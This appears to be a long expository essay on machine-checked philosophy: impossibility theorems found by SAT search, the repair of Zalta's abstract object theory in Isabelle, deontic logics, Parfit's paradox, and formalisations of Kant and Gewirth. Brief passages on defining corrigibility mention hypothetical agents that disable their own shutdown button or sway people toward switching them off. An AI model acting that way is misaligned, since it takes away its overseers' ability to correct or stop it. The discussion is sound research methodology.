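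1. {silver} is better than {gold, bronze}. Adding "nothing" to both shows that {silver, nothing} is at least as good as {gold, bronze, nothing}.
2. {bronze, nothing} is better than {nothing}. Adding gold to both shows that {gold, bronze, nothing} is at least as good as {gold, nothing}.
3. {gold, nothing} is better than {silver, nothing}, by top monotonicity.
4. So {silver, nothing} is better than itself, which is impossible.

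In 2000, Walter Bossert, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu published a theorem that these axioms single out one ranking, which compares two sets by their worst objects and, if those are equal, by their best. Ricardo Arlegi pointed out in 2003 that this ranking violates independence. The ranking puts {silver} above {gold, bronze} but reverses the order once both sets also contain "nothing". Geist and Endriss's program showed that *no* ranking satisfies the four axioms, which Arlegi had not shown. Geist and Endriss then found the short proof by hand.

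The program searched all combinations of 20 axioms from the literature, including basic requirements such as transitivity. Checking each of the roughly one million combinations for every number of objects from one to eight would have meant solving nearly 8.5 million problems, which would take about 100 days at one second each. But if some axioms are inconsistent, adding more axioms or objects cannot make them consistent, and if they are consistent, so is every smaller selection of them. The program used these facts to skip most of the problems, alternating every 15 minutes between working up from small selections and working down from large ones. It finished in about a day.

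It found 312,432 inconsistent combinations. Most were uninteresting because they contained a smaller inconsistent combination. After removing these, and counting each combination only at the smallest number of objects for which it fails, Geist and Endriss had 84 impossibility theorems.

### What made the search possible

Every problem the program faced was finite. With six objects there are about 10⁹⁷ ways to rank the sets, but a formula with about 4,000 variables describes all of them, and a SAT solver took about five seconds to show that no ranking satisfies both of a well-known pair of axioms. A SAT solver always reaches an answer given enough time and memory, whereas the tools used on Gödel's argument sometimes find neither a proof nor a countermodel.

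Geist and Endriss proved that an impossibility for six objects also holds for any larger number, provided that every axiom involved has a certain form. Tang and Lin had to prove new induction steps for each theorem, but this single result covers all axioms of that form. Such an axiom may state that something holds for all objects or sets, or that a suitable object exists within a set the axiom has already mentioned. If a ranking satisfies the axiom, it still does after one removes some objects and every set that contained them, because the remaining sets keep all their members. A ranking for seven objects that satisfied the axioms would therefore yield one for six. The result doesn't cover an axiom such as "there are at least three objects", which becomes false when too few are left. The search could also miss impossibilities that first appear with nine or more objects.

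Finding a suitable small case can itself be difficult. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) used a solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic to prove a result about voting rules that involve chance. A crucial step was finding a set of profiles small enough for the solver but large enough to produce a contradiction. According to the paper, it is unlikely that anyone would have found the proof without a computer, because hand proofs of much weaker results were already complicated.

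Geist and Endriss's search also depended on a fixed language that could not express neutrality, the condition that the ranking of sets must not depend on the names of the objects. Their program therefore could not rediscover a known theorem that uses neutrality. People had also written all 20 axioms beforehand. A program that tried every combination of Scott's five axioms would have only 31 combinations to check, but it would not find Benzmüller's 2022 version, because two of that version's three axioms are not among those five. Those two are theorems of Scott's theory, so a program could also try theorems as axioms, but there are infinitely many theorems.

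The rival definitions of corrigibility would be good candidates for such a search. Someone would first have to write them in a common language and prove that conflicts between them in a small model persist in larger ones.

### Telling interesting results from trivial ones

The program reduced 312,432 inconsistencies to 84 with a purely formal test, but Geist and Endriss sorted the 84 themselves. Some were known theorems or variations on them. Others followed directly from stronger results on the list, because some of the 20 axioms imply others. Geist and Endriss considered only one of the 84 completely obvious, the conflict between an axiom that favours uncertainty and one that opposes it.

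The rest were new but not equally interesting. One theorem uses only half of an axiom called dominance, a stronger relative of simple dominance. This half says that adding an object better than everything in a set improves the set. The other half says that adding an object worse than everything in the set makes the set worse. Geist and Endriss thought it unreasonable to accept one half without the other, so they did not find the theorem very exciting, although it is as correct as the others.

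Geist and Endriss were more impressed by a conflict among three axioms that do not include any form of dominance, since every impossibility theorem they knew of in the field had used it. The three axioms are a strict form of independence, simple uncertainty aversion and "monotone consistency", which requires the union of two sets to be at least as good as one of them. The last two are compatible even though one favours small sets and the other large ones, because Arlegi had shown that ranking sets by their worst object and then by their best satisfies both. Geist and Endriss therefore had to know which axioms people find reasonable, what earlier theorems had assumed and which rankings researchers considered natural to see that the theorem was interesting, and none of this was in the formula they gave the solver.

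## Building and repairing a whole theory: abstract object theory

The arguments and axioms discussed so far were finished before anyone gave them to a program, but a philosophical theory is rarely finished. Its author keeps adding definitions and theorems, and a change to one part can cause problems elsewhere. Edward Zalta first published abstract object theory in 1983 and still revises it in an online monograph, *Principia Logico-Metaphysica*. Daniel Kirchner put a large part of the theory into Isabelle/HOL, which led to changes in the theory.

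### Exemplifying and encoding

Zalta (2026), in *Further Explanation of the Distinction Underlying the Theory*, concludes that "is" has two meanings, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Ernst Mally. A real detective *exemplifies* the property of being a detective. Sherlock Holmes only *encodes* it, meaning it is one of the properties by which we identify him. He exemplifies different properties, such as being fictional and *not* being a detective, so nobody could have hired him. Everything exemplifies either a given property or its negation, but Holmes encodes neither having a mole on his left foot nor not having one.

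In symbols, F*x* means that *x* exemplifies F, and *x*F means that *x* encodes F. Ordinary objects are those that could be concrete, and they encode nothing. Abstract objects could not be concrete. The central axiom provides a great many of them:

```
∃x (A!x ∧ ∀F (xF ↔ φ))
```

A! means "is abstract", and φ can be any condition on properties that doesn't mention *x*. So for any such condition, some abstract object encodes exactly the properties that meet it. There is only one such object, because abstract objects that necessarily encode the same properties are identical.

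The round square is a good test of the theory. Alexius Meinong, whom Zalta quotes, held that every thought is about something, so a thought about the round square must be about something too. But if an object exemplified both roundness and squareness, it would be round and not round, and every statement would follow from that contradiction. In Zalta's theory, let φ be "F is roundness or F is squareness". The axiom then implies that there is an abstract object that encodes only these two properties. The law that nothing square is round applies only to exemplifying, so there is no contradiction. The object exemplifies neither roundness nor squareness, but it does exemplify being abstract and, when someone thinks about it, being thought about.

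Zalta uses the same axiom to define Platonic Forms, possible worlds and numbers. Kirchner and colleagues note that this core axiom has stayed the same in every version of the theory. The rules for building complex properties have changed between versions.

### A paradox and a loophole

Zalta's theory has terms for complex properties. The term [λ*x* φ] means "being an *x* such that φ", so *x* should exemplify [λ*x* φ] exactly when φ is true of *x*. Logicians call this rule beta-conversion. Now consider the property of encoding something that one does not exemplify:

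```
K:  [λx ∃F (xF ∧ ¬Fx)]
```

The round square would have this property, since it encodes roundness without exemplifying it. The central axiom also implies that there is an abstract object *k* that encodes only K. Does *k* exemplify K?

1. Suppose it does. Then *k* encodes some property that it does not exemplify. K is the only property it encodes, so *k* does not exemplify K.
2. Suppose it does not. Then K is a property that *k* encodes and does not exemplify. That is all it takes to have K, so *k* exemplifies K.

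Each answer implies the other. Romane Clark described this paradox in 1978, and George Boolos later reconstructed it independently. Zalta avoided it with a rule of grammar that barred statements about encoding from the condition in a property term, so the expression for K was not a term.

The rule had a loophole. A property term could contain a definite description, and statements inside the description did not count as part of the condition. This was harmless as long as the description did not mention the variable *x*, but nobody had considered what happens when it does. Let U be a property that everything has, and read ι*y* as "the *y* such that". The following term obeyed the rule:

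```
K′:  [λx U ιy (y = x ∧ ∃F (xF ∧ ¬Fx))]
```

If *x* encodes a property that it does not exemplify, *x* is the only thing that fits the description, and since everything has U, the condition is true. If *x* encodes no such property, nothing fits the description. A simple statement about something that doesn't exist is false in this logic, as in the one-premise version of Anselm's argument, so the condition is false. K′ is therefore true of exactly the same things as K would have been, and an object that encodes only K′ leads to the same contradiction.

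### How Kirchner found it

Kirchner was trying to embed the theory in HOL, not looking for a paradox. Oppenheimer and Zalta had argued that logics like HOL cannot represent the theory, because HOL turns every condition into a function and the theory must not turn every condition into a property. In a university course project, Kirchner proved that Benzmüller's early attempts at an embedding were inconsistent. Kirchner then tried again in a 2017 master's thesis, *Representation and Partial Automation of the Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Isabelle/HOL*, using a model that the logician Peter Aczel had proposed.

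In Aczel's model, an abstract object is the set of properties it encodes. The model assigns each abstract object a proxy from a stock of basic objects, and the abstract object exemplifies whatever properties its proxy has. There are more sets of properties than basic objects, so some abstract objects share a proxy. Those objects exemplify exactly the same properties, even though they encode different ones. A condition can therefore define a property in the model only if it is never true of one object and false of another with the same proxy.

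Conditions that don't mention encoding pass this test, because their truth depends only on proxies. Kirchner expected every property term in the theory to pass and tried to verify this. According to *Theory Thesis*, the Isabelle file that contains the text of the thesis, terms with the variable in an encoding statement inside a description failed, so he could not prove beta-conversion for them. Kirchner first thought the model needed a restriction. To find out which one, he *assumed* beta-conversion for these terms and studied the consequences, which included "False".

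Because of the abstraction layer, the proof used only the theory's own axioms and rules, so Kirchner could immediately translate it back into Zalta's notation. Zalta confirmed it, and they later traced the problem to the descriptions and saw that the old paradox had returned. The embedding itself remained consistent because it gave the troublesome terms a nonstandard meaning, which meant it didn't match the theory at exactly the point where the theory was wrong.

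### Terms that denote nothing

Banning encoding inside descriptions too would have closed the loophole, but it would also have excluded harmless terms that the monograph used. Kirchner offered several other options. The eventual repair dropped the grammatical rule and allowed some property terms to denote nothing, just as "the largest positive integer" denotes nothing. Zalta's theory already used a free logic, which allows for empty terms, to handle descriptions, and the repair extended it to property terms. Beta-conversion now applies only to terms that denote something.

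K is thus a proper term again, but it denotes no property, and the two steps of the paradox now prove this. Since no property is identical to K, the axiom's object that encodes exactly the properties identical to K is just the object that encodes nothing.

More generally, such a term denotes nothing if its condition is true of one object and false of another, even though the two necessarily exemplify the same properties. If the term did denote a property, only the first object would exemplify it.

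An early model by Dana Scott is a simple example. It amounts to Aczel's model with a single proxy for all abstract objects, so the round square and the object that encodes nothing exemplify exactly the same properties. But of the two, only the round square encodes a property it doesn't exemplify, so no property can correspond to K.

The repaired theory can express more than the old one. For example, it accepts the condition "being such that Holmes encodes being a detective", which the old theory's rule of grammar excluded. The condition is harmless because it is true of everything or of nothing.

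Zalta acknowledges in *Definitions in a Hyperintensional Free Logic* that the repair also made definitions harder to write. For example, the theory counts two properties as identical if the same objects necessarily encode them. No object encodes a property that doesn't exist, so by this definition all empty terms would stand for the same property. Kirchner and colleagues explain that the definition must therefore require both terms to denote something.

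### Propositions and possible worlds

Another change began as a way to save work. In the old theory, only formulas that did not mention encoding denoted propositions. To reproduce this restriction in Isabelle, Kirchner would have needed two versions of "not", "if", "every" and so on. He used one version for all formulas, so every formula denoted a proposition in his models.

This suggested that the theory could allow the same. Under one of its axioms, an object necessarily encodes whatever it possibly encodes, so a statement about encoding is either necessarily true or necessarily false. Such a statement could therefore denote a necessarily true or necessarily false proposition. Zalta's theory now has a theorem that every formula denotes a proposition.

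The theorem about possible worlds became more general as a result. By this theorem, a proposition is necessarily true if and only if it is true at every possible world. Zalta defines a possible world as a certain kind of abstract object, and a proposition *p* is true at a world if the world encodes the property of being such that *p*. The theorem now also covers "Holmes encodes being a detective", a formula that previously denoted no proposition.

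The theory's worlds are abstract objects, whereas the worlds in the Isabelle model are part of the machinery that defines "necessarily". Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo and Zalta had discussed whether the two kinds of world correspond. Kirchner proved that they do, in the sense that every world of either kind has a counterpart of the other kind at which the same propositions are true.

### From six properties to sixteen

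The monograph had claimed that if the theory is true, there must be at least six properties: being concrete, being ordinary, being concrete if concrete, and the negations of these three. The Isabelle model suggested that the minimum was higher.

One of the theory's axioms rules out modal collapse by requiring that there could have been a concrete object that is not actually concrete, such as a bridge that someone might have built but nobody did. A model therefore needs at least two possible worlds, the actual one and one where the bridge is concrete. The central axiom adds at least one abstract object. The bridge exemplifies being ordinary and the abstract object does not, so they need different basic objects in the model.

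With two basic objects and two worlds, there are four combinations. In the smallest model, a property is simply an answer, yes or no, for each combination:

| Property | Bridge, actual world | Bridge, other world | Abstract object, actual world | Abstract object, other world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being concrete | no | yes | no | no |
| Being ordinary | yes | yes | no | no |
| Being concrete if concrete | yes | yes | yes | yes |
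| Being such that something not actually concrete is concrete | no | yes | no | yes |

There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to fill in such a row. The first three rows and their negations are the original six properties. The fourth row was missing from the old count, and combining it with those six produces all the others. For example, "being abstract and such that something not actually concrete is concrete" has a "yes" only in the last column. Similar combinations have their only "yes" in each of the other columns. Joining these with "or" gives every possible row except the one with no "yes", which was already among the six.

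But this calculation is about models, so the number sixteen could have been an artifact of the models rather than a consequence of the theory. Kirchner and colleagues looked for a proof inside the theory and found one, which is now in the monograph.

They describe this as their general way of working:

1. Build a model of the theory and conjecture that whatever is true in it is provable.
2. Look for statements that are true in the model and that the theory can express.
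3. Try to prove them from the axioms alone.
4. If this works, there is a new theorem. If not, the model may need refining.

The count of properties went through all four steps and ended in a theorem, but other cases ended differently. In the 2017 model, if two abstract objects exemplify the same properties, then "admiring the one" and "admiring the other" are the same property. Nothing in the theory requires this, so Kirchner proposed changing the model by letting an object's proxy vary between the "states" that the embedding already used. In the case of the paradox, the theory implied something that was false in the model. Kirchner at first suspected the model there too, but the theory had to change. A mismatch alone doesn't determine which of the two is at fault.

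### The natural numbers

A larger test was whether the theory could provide a foundation for arithmetic. The Dedekind-Peano postulates describe the natural numbers:

- Zero is a natural number.
- Zero does not come directly after any natural number.
- No two natural numbers have the same successor.
- If zero has a property, and the successor of every natural number with the property has it too, then all natural numbers have it.
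- Every natural number has exactly one successor.

*Seminar on Axiomatic Metaphysics Lecture 10 Frege Numbers (Part 2)* (Zalta and Nodelman, 2024) derives all five with a method that goes back to Gottlob Frege. Roughly, the number of planets is the abstract object that encodes every property exemplified by exactly as many things as there are planets. Only "discernible" things count, meaning those that differ from everything else in some property they exemplify. Without this restriction, abstract objects that share a proxy would cause trouble, because they exemplify all the same properties.

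The next relation holds between a number and its successor. One number directly precedes another if, for some property F and some thing *u* that has F, the second is the number of Fs and the first is the number of Fs other than *u*. For example, seven directly precedes eight because there are eight planets and seven planets other than Neptune.

After the repair, some complex terms denote nothing, so Zalta and Nodelman could not assume that this condition defines a relation. They had to add an axiom that it does. To support the axiom, they describe an Aczel model in which it is true. The model's basic objects include a copy of the natural numbers.

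The last postulate is the hardest to prove, because it implies that there are infinitely many numbers. Frege's idea was to count the numbers themselves. There are three numbers from zero to two, so three comes directly after two. In general, the number of numbers from zero to *n* comes directly after *n*. The proof assumes nothing about how many concrete things there are.

Kirchner (2022) checked the derivation in Isabelle as part of a 527-page dissertation. Kirchner (2024) summarizes that work in *Computer-Verified Foundations of Metaphysics* and reports that the postulates follow and that the theory is consistent if HOL is. The earlier repairs had also helped with the mathematics. According to Kirchner, a better understanding of when relations exist made new results about numbers possible, and Zalta and Nodelman use a "Kirchner Theorem" to show that if one number precedes another, it does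 so necessarily.

In *Number Theory and Infinity Without Mathematics*, Nodelman and Zalta (2024) present the construction as having no mathematical primitives. Isabelle can confirm that the derivation uses no undefined mathematical terms, but not whether the added axiom is a principle of metaphysics, as Nodelman and Zalta believe, or mathematics in other words. A skeptic could point out that the axiom's only obvious purpose is to make arithmetic work.

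The method may also be reaching a limit. A more general version of the theory includes abstract *relations* and can treat whole mathematical theories as abstract objects. This version may be stronger than standard set theory and therefore stronger than HOL, in which case HOL could not provide a model of it. Kirchner calls implementing this version an unsolved challenge.

### What the machine contributed

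Leo-II derived a contradiction from Gödel's axioms by itself, but nobody reports that a program found the one in abstract object theory by itself. Isabelle showed that an expected rule failed in the model, and it verified the contradiction that followed when Kirchner assumed the rule. It also guaranteed that a repaired theory had a model. But Kirchner chose the model, formed the conjecture that led to the discovery and decided which assumption to try. People also devised the repairs, and Zalta had to decide which of them still gave the theory he wanted.

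Some of the benefit came from encoding the theory, before any search for proofs. Fitelson and Zalta had run parts of the theory through Prover9 years earlier without noticing the loophole. Kirchner had to give every kind of term a meaning in a model, including terms that no one had used in a proof. The change to propositions also came from the encoding, since it started with a decision not to define every connective twice.

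It was also unusually easy to judge whether a repair was acceptable. No theorem in the monograph had used any of the paradoxical terms, so Kirchner and colleagues could require that a repair keep all the important theorems. And Zalta, who co-supervised the thesis with Benzmüller, was available to say what the theory was supposed to achieve.

### Concepts without a settled theory

Unlike abstract object theory, concepts such as corrigibility have no stable core of axioms that has survived decades of revision and no large collection of theorems that a repair must preserve. Soares, Thornley and Thorstad want different things from a corrigible agent, and none of them can decide the question for the others.

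The first half of Kirchner's working cycle would still be useful. Someone modeling Thornley's requirement that an agent not try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button would have to decide what "try" means. It could refer to the agent's preferences, or to how much its actions change the probability that someone presses the button. On the second reading, an agent that does its job badly might count as trying to cause a shutdown, because poor work makes people want to switch it off. A small model would reveal this consequence quickly, even if no one had proved any theorems about corrigibility.

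When Kirchner's model and Zalta's theory conflicted, either could be wrong, but Kirchner and Zalta both knew what the theory was. If a model of corrigibility has an unwelcome consequence, it is less clear what should happen next, because the fault could also lie in the translation of "try" or in the idea that corrigibility is one thing.

Judgments about particular cases could partly replace the missing theorems. Researchers could collect cases in which they agree on how a corrigible agent should behave, and reject any definition that gives the wrong answer in one of them. This would probably work for an agent that disables its own shutdown button, but it would not work for an agent that encourages people to switch it off to avert a catastrophe, because Thornley and Thorstad disagree about that case.

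## Testing logics of obligation and ethical theories

Definitions of corrigibility consist largely of requirements, such as not deceiving the programmers. Automated reasoning about requirements needs a deontic logic, which is a logic of obligation and permission. Researchers disagree about which deontic logic to use, and the choice can determine whether an ordinary set of rules is consistent.

### Duties that arise when someone breaks a duty

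The simplest candidate is standard deontic logic, in which O*p*, "it ought to be the case that *p*", means that *p* is true at every ideal world. There must always be at least one ideal world. Duties therefore never conflict, since *p* and its negation can't both be true at the same world.

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm described four sentences that this logic cannot handle. Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, found the same pattern in the European Union's data protection law:

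1. A company must process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. It must keep the data if it processes them lawfully.
4. The company has processed some data unlawfully.

The first two sentences come from the law. The third might come from a contract with a customer, and the fourth is the kind of fact the law exists to deal with. The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let *l* stand for "the company processed the data lawfully" and *e* for "the company erases the data":

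```
1. O l
2. ¬l → O e
3. O(l → ¬e)
4. ¬l
```

Lines 2 and 4 imply O*e*, so the company erases the data at every ideal world. But lines 1 and 3 imply that at every ideal world the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them. Since there is at least one ideal world, this is a contradiction. Four provers derived the contradiction, and because everything follows from a contradiction, they also proved that someone has a duty to kill the boss. Benzmüller and Parent had added that statement to show how dangerous such a reasoner could be.

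Rewriting the conditionals doesn't help. If line 2 becomes O(¬*l* → *e*), it follows from line 1 alone, because "if the processing was unlawful, the company erases the data" is trivially true whenever the processing was lawful. Line 1 would also imply that it ought to be the case that if the processing was unlawful, someone kills the boss. If line 3 becomes *l* → O¬*e*, it follows trivially from line 4.

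Standard deontic logic sorts worlds only into ideal and non-ideal ones, but Chisholm's puzzle is about what to do when the ideal is unattainable. Dyadic deontic logics therefore use a two-place operator, O(*q*/*p*), which means that *q* is obligatory given *p*. In System E, the logic mentioned earlier, which is due to the logician Lennart Åqvist, this means that *q* is true at all the best worlds where *p* is true. Suppose the best worlds are those where the company processes data lawfully and keeps it, the second-best are those where it processes the data unlawfully and erases it, and the worst are those where it processes the data unlawfully and keeps it. Then the company ought to process the data lawfully, ought to keep it given lawful processing, and ought to erase it given unlawful processing. These obligations are all consistent with the company having broken the law.

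In System E, however, the company has no unconditional duty to erase the data, because unconditional duties depend on the best worlds, and there the company keeps the data. To get practical advice, the user has to ask what is obligatory *given* what has already happened. The user also has to write the second sentence with the new operator. With the old line 2, the company would have to both keep and erase the data at the best worlds. There could then be no best worlds, so everything would be obligatory, including killing the boss.

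A dyadic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones can handle even the old version. Benzmüller and Parent reran the same four lines and changed only the line that imports the logic. This time Nitpick found a model, the provers derived a duty to erase the data, and Nitpick refuted the claims that there is a duty to keep them or to kill the boss. In a model of this logic, each situation has its own list of obligatory statements, and there need not be an ideal world where all of them are true. The drawback is that a natural inference fails. The data ought to be processed lawfully, and it ought to be the case that lawfully processed data are kept, but it doesn't follow that the data ought to be kept.

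### LogiKEy

Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, expect the search for the most suitable deontic logic to remain open for quite some time, so they propose a method, LogiKEy, for trying out different logics on the same problem. Some deontic logics don't even use possible worlds. Input/output logic, for example, starts with a list of rules of the form "if *a*, then *b*" and determines which rules apply to the facts.

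LogiKEy has three layers, all written in higher-order logic with the embedding technique described earlier. The first contains the logics, the second contains ethical or legal theories stated in one of those logics, and the third contains particular cases. If a case produces an absurd result, the user can change the theory or the logic. The main criterion of success for the first layer is that each logic's embedding is faithful. The embedding of System E takes about 30 lines of Isabelle and has been proved faithful.

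The intended application is a separate "ethical reasoner" inside an autonomous system. Another component, such as a neural network, proposes an action, and the reasoner checks it against explicit rules before the system carries it out. A smart home that continuously handles personal data could check its own compliance with data protection law this way.

Being able to change everything makes experiments easy to run but failures harder to interpret. When the four sentences turned out to be inconsistent, it was easy to blame the logic, because everyone agrees that the law makes sense. In a disputed ethical question, an unwelcome result could come from a flaw in the logic or the theory, or it could be a correct result that the user dislikes.

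### The mere addition paradox

Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox is such a question. It compares three populations. In A, everyone has a very good life. A-plus contains the same people and some additional ones, whose lives are less good but still worth living. B is as large as A-plus, and everyone in it is equally well off, at a level slightly above the average in A-plus but below the level in A. Three judgements seem plausible:

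- **A is better than B.** Otherwise, repeating the step from A to B many times would lead to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than A.
- **A-plus is at least as good as A.** Adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
- **B is better than A-plus.** It has a higher average, a higher total and no inequality.

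If "better than" is transitive, the last two judgements imply that B is better than A, which contradicts the first. The philosopher Larry Temkin and others have suggested giving up transitivity.

Parent and Benzmüller encoded the paradox in system E. They define "A is at least as good as B" as "A is permitted, given that either A or B is the case". For A to be *better* than B, B must also be forbidden under the same condition. Comparisons between populations therefore depend on how possible worlds are ranked and on what counts as a "best" world. A world can be best because it is at least as good as every other (optimality) or because no other is better (maximality). David Lewis's rule, which doesn't rely on best worlds, makes *q* obligatory given *p* if there is a world where both are true and *q* is also true at every world at least as good as that one where *p* is true.

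Parent and Benzmüller then tested several weaker substitutes for transitivity. A ranking is quasi-transitive if "strictly better" is transitive, even if "equally good" is not. It is acyclic if no chain of strictly better worlds leads back to its starting point. An interval order is quasi-transitive and makes any two worlds comparable, but it can ignore small differences. This means *a* can be as good as *b*, and *b* as good as *c*, without *a* being as good as *c*. The table shows when the three judgements are consistent.

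| Ranking of worlds | Optimality | Maximality | Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Transitive, any two worlds comparable | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Transitive | Inconsistent | Inconsistent in finite models | Inconsistent |
| Interval order | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Quasi-transitive | Consistent | Inconsistent in finite models | Consistent |
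| Acyclic | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

The second row matters for AI systems that maximize a utility function. Such a function gives each world a number, so its ranking is transitive and any two worlds are comparable. Under each of the three definitions, the ranking must violate at least one of the judgements. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley connects several impossibility theorems from ethics to the difficulty of combining independent objectives in one such function.

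According to Parent and Benzmüller, the literature had generally overlooked the possibility of weakening transitivity instead of rejecting it. Weakening it to acyclicity avoids the contradiction under all three definitions, as a model with three worlds, one for each population, shows. The A-world is better than the B-world, the B-world is better than the A-plus-world, and the A-world and the A-plus-world are equally good. Because of that tie, there is no cycle of strictly better worlds. But A is not better than A-plus, even though A is better than B and B is better than A-plus. People who find it absurd to give up transitivity will probably find this absurd too.

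Quasi-transitivity rules out that model, since it would make A better than A-plus. With optimality, the judgements are still consistent, but only in more complicated models. One such model has four worlds:

- The A-world is better than both of two B-worlds, which are equally good.
- The A-plus-world is exactly as good as the A-world and the first B-world.
- The A-plus-world and the second B-world are not comparable at all.

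The A-plus-world is therefore not optimal among the A-plus- and B-worlds, because it is not at least as good as the second B-world. The first B-world is optimal, so B counts as better than A-plus, even though neither B-world is better than the A-plus-world. Someone who says that B is better than A-plus because it is more equal and has a higher average presumably means more than this.

With maximality, Sledgehammer showed that quasi-transitivity leads to a contradiction in models with up to seven worlds, but it ran out of time with eight. The general result needed a proof by hand:

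1. By the second judgement, there is an A-plus-world *x* such that no A-world or A-plus-world is better than it.
2. By the third judgement, A-plus is forbidden given A-plus or B. So some A-plus- or B-world is better than *x*, and by step 1 it must be a B-world.
3. By the first judgement, B is forbidden given A or B. So some A- or B-world is better still.
4. By quasi-transitivity, this world is also better than *x*. By step 1 it is therefore another B-world, and step 3 applies to it in turn.

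The worlds keep getting better and none repeats, so there must be infinitely many. Nitpick is limited to finite models, so it could not have found such a model. The proof also settled an open question about the logic by showing that, with maximality and a transitive or quasi-transitive ranking, some formulas have only infinite models.

So one could keep transitivity and all three judgements by allowing an infinite series of better and better worlds. Parent and Benzmüller consider this questionable, because everything is obligatory under maximality when there are no best worlds.

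Most of the other results came quickly. Isabelle checks Parent and Benzmüller's file on the logic itself, which contains 82 problems, in 1 minute and 50 seconds on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. One of these problems is whether duties under a given condition can conflict. They cannot if there is always a best world among those that meet the condition. Without this assumption they can, and Nitpick finds a countermodel with three worlds. Parent and Benzmüller make no claim about what the results mean for ethics, and leave it to philosophers to decide whether their encoding makes the repugnant conclusion more or less attractive.

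### Kant's test

Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, added it to an Isabelle version of Carmo and Jones's logic. Kant called such a principle a maxim, and Singh represents it by three parts: circumstances C, an act A and a goal G. One example is to make a false promise to pay back a loan (A) when short of money (C), in order to get cash easily (G). The other definitions, for a maxim M and a person *s*, are roughly:

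```
s wills M:               C → A(s)
M is effective for s:    (s wills M) ↔ G
```

A maxim is not universalizable for *s* if it is never effective for *s* at a world where everyone wills it. The new axiom prohibits such maxims. For example, if everyone who needed cash made false promises, nobody would lend money, so making a false promise would not get anyone cash.

This follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, in which a maxim is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone followed it. Another reading, in which a maxim is wrong only if universal adoption would make the act impossible, has trouble explaining why violence is wrong. If every mother killed her crying children in order to sleep, killing would still be possible. On Korsgaard's reading, the maxim is wrong because a mother who wills it also wills to be alive, and if everyone followed it, her own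 mother might have killed her.

Singh first applied the axiom to all maxims, and the resulting theory was inconsistent. One example of how this can happen, built from the definitions above, is the maxim "when everyone is eating breakfast, eat breakfast in order to square the circle". Everyone wills it automatically, and it never achieves its goal, so the axiom prohibits it. This means that, given that everyone is eating breakfast, I ought not to be eating breakfast. Carmo and Jones's logic rules out impossible duties like this one, so this is a contradiction.

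Singh therefore restricted the axiom to "well-formed" maxims, whose circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. Singh considered this a philosophical discovery. A principle like "do X when doing X, for the sake of X" can't guide anyone's actions. Nitpick confirmed that the restricted theory is consistent.

Singh also wrote eight tests based on the literature on Kant. For example, duties should never contradict one another, whatever is obligatory for one person should be obligatory for everyone, and the theory should be able to prohibit violence as well as false promises. Singh's version passed all eight. An earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the logic without any version of Kant's rule passed none.

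The formula for "well-formed" is much stronger than its English description. It requires the statements "if C, then A(*s*)" and "if C, then G" to be false, and the axiom applies only if they are false at every world. An if-then statement of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So whenever the axiom applies, the circumstances hold at every world, the person does not perform the act, and nobody achieves the goal. But then there is no world where everyone wills the maxim, so the maxim is trivially not universalizable, and the axiom prohibits it regardless of its content.

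Isabelle's proof that lying is wrong supports this. It uses the assumptions that the maxim is well-formed and that its circumstances hold, but not the definition of lying or the assumption that people stop believing a statement if everyone lies about it. The same proof would show that it is wrong to eat when hungry, if we assumed that this maxim is well-formed too. Isabelle also accepted a proof that a well-formed maxim about joking is permissible. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the assumptions of that proof contradict the axiom, so anything would follow from them.

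The tests could not reveal the mistake, because none of them checks that the theory *allows* some harmless maxim. The consistency check could not reveal it either, since a rule that prohibits far too much can still be consistent. Requiring only that the circumstances not *necessarily* imply the act or the goal would be closer to the English description. The published proof about lying would then fail, and a new proof would presumably have to use the facts about trust.

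Even a correct formula would face an older problem, which philosophers call the tailoring objection. Suppose a man's maxim is to lie for money whenever his name is John Doe. This maxim passes Kant's test because too few people have that name for their lies to undermine trust. One can reply that a person's name is morally irrelevant, but then someone has to say which circumstances are relevant. Singh acknowledges this limitation.

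The same problem affects serious cases. In one well-known example, a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding. Critics say the maxim "lie to murderers to protect their victims" defeats itself, because murderers would stop believing the answers. Korsgaard points out that the murderer must be hiding his intentions, so the maxim is really about lying to a liar, and that maxim passes the test. Similarly, a drone that has to decide whether to bomb a factory next to a hospital would need a description of its act before the test could begin. The prover receives the maxim as input, so most of the moral judgement happens before the prover runs.

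### Gewirth's argument

Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from something that every agent has to accept. His Principle of Generic Consistency requires agents to respect other agents' freedom and well-being as well as their own. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

1. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
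3. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
4. I claim this right only because I am an agent, so I must accept that every agent has it.

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded Gewirth's argument in Isabelle, and they added a stronger version the following year. They extended Carmo and Jones's logic with quantifiers, to express "any purpose", and with David Kaplan's logic of words like "I", to express what is true from an agent's own point of view. In the weaker version, each agent must accept "*I* have a right to freedom and well-being", while in the stronger version each must accept that *every* agent has this right.

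The Isabelle file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, needs nine axioms besides those of the logic. Several were not among Gewirth's stated premises:

| Premise | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Whoever acts for a purpose regards it as good | Gewirth |
| Whatever an agent needs for a good purpose is also good | Gewirth |
| Every purpose requires freedom and well-being | Gewirth |
| Being an agent is an essential property | Added |
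| If something is possible, it ought to be the case, given that it is necessarily good for the agent | Added |
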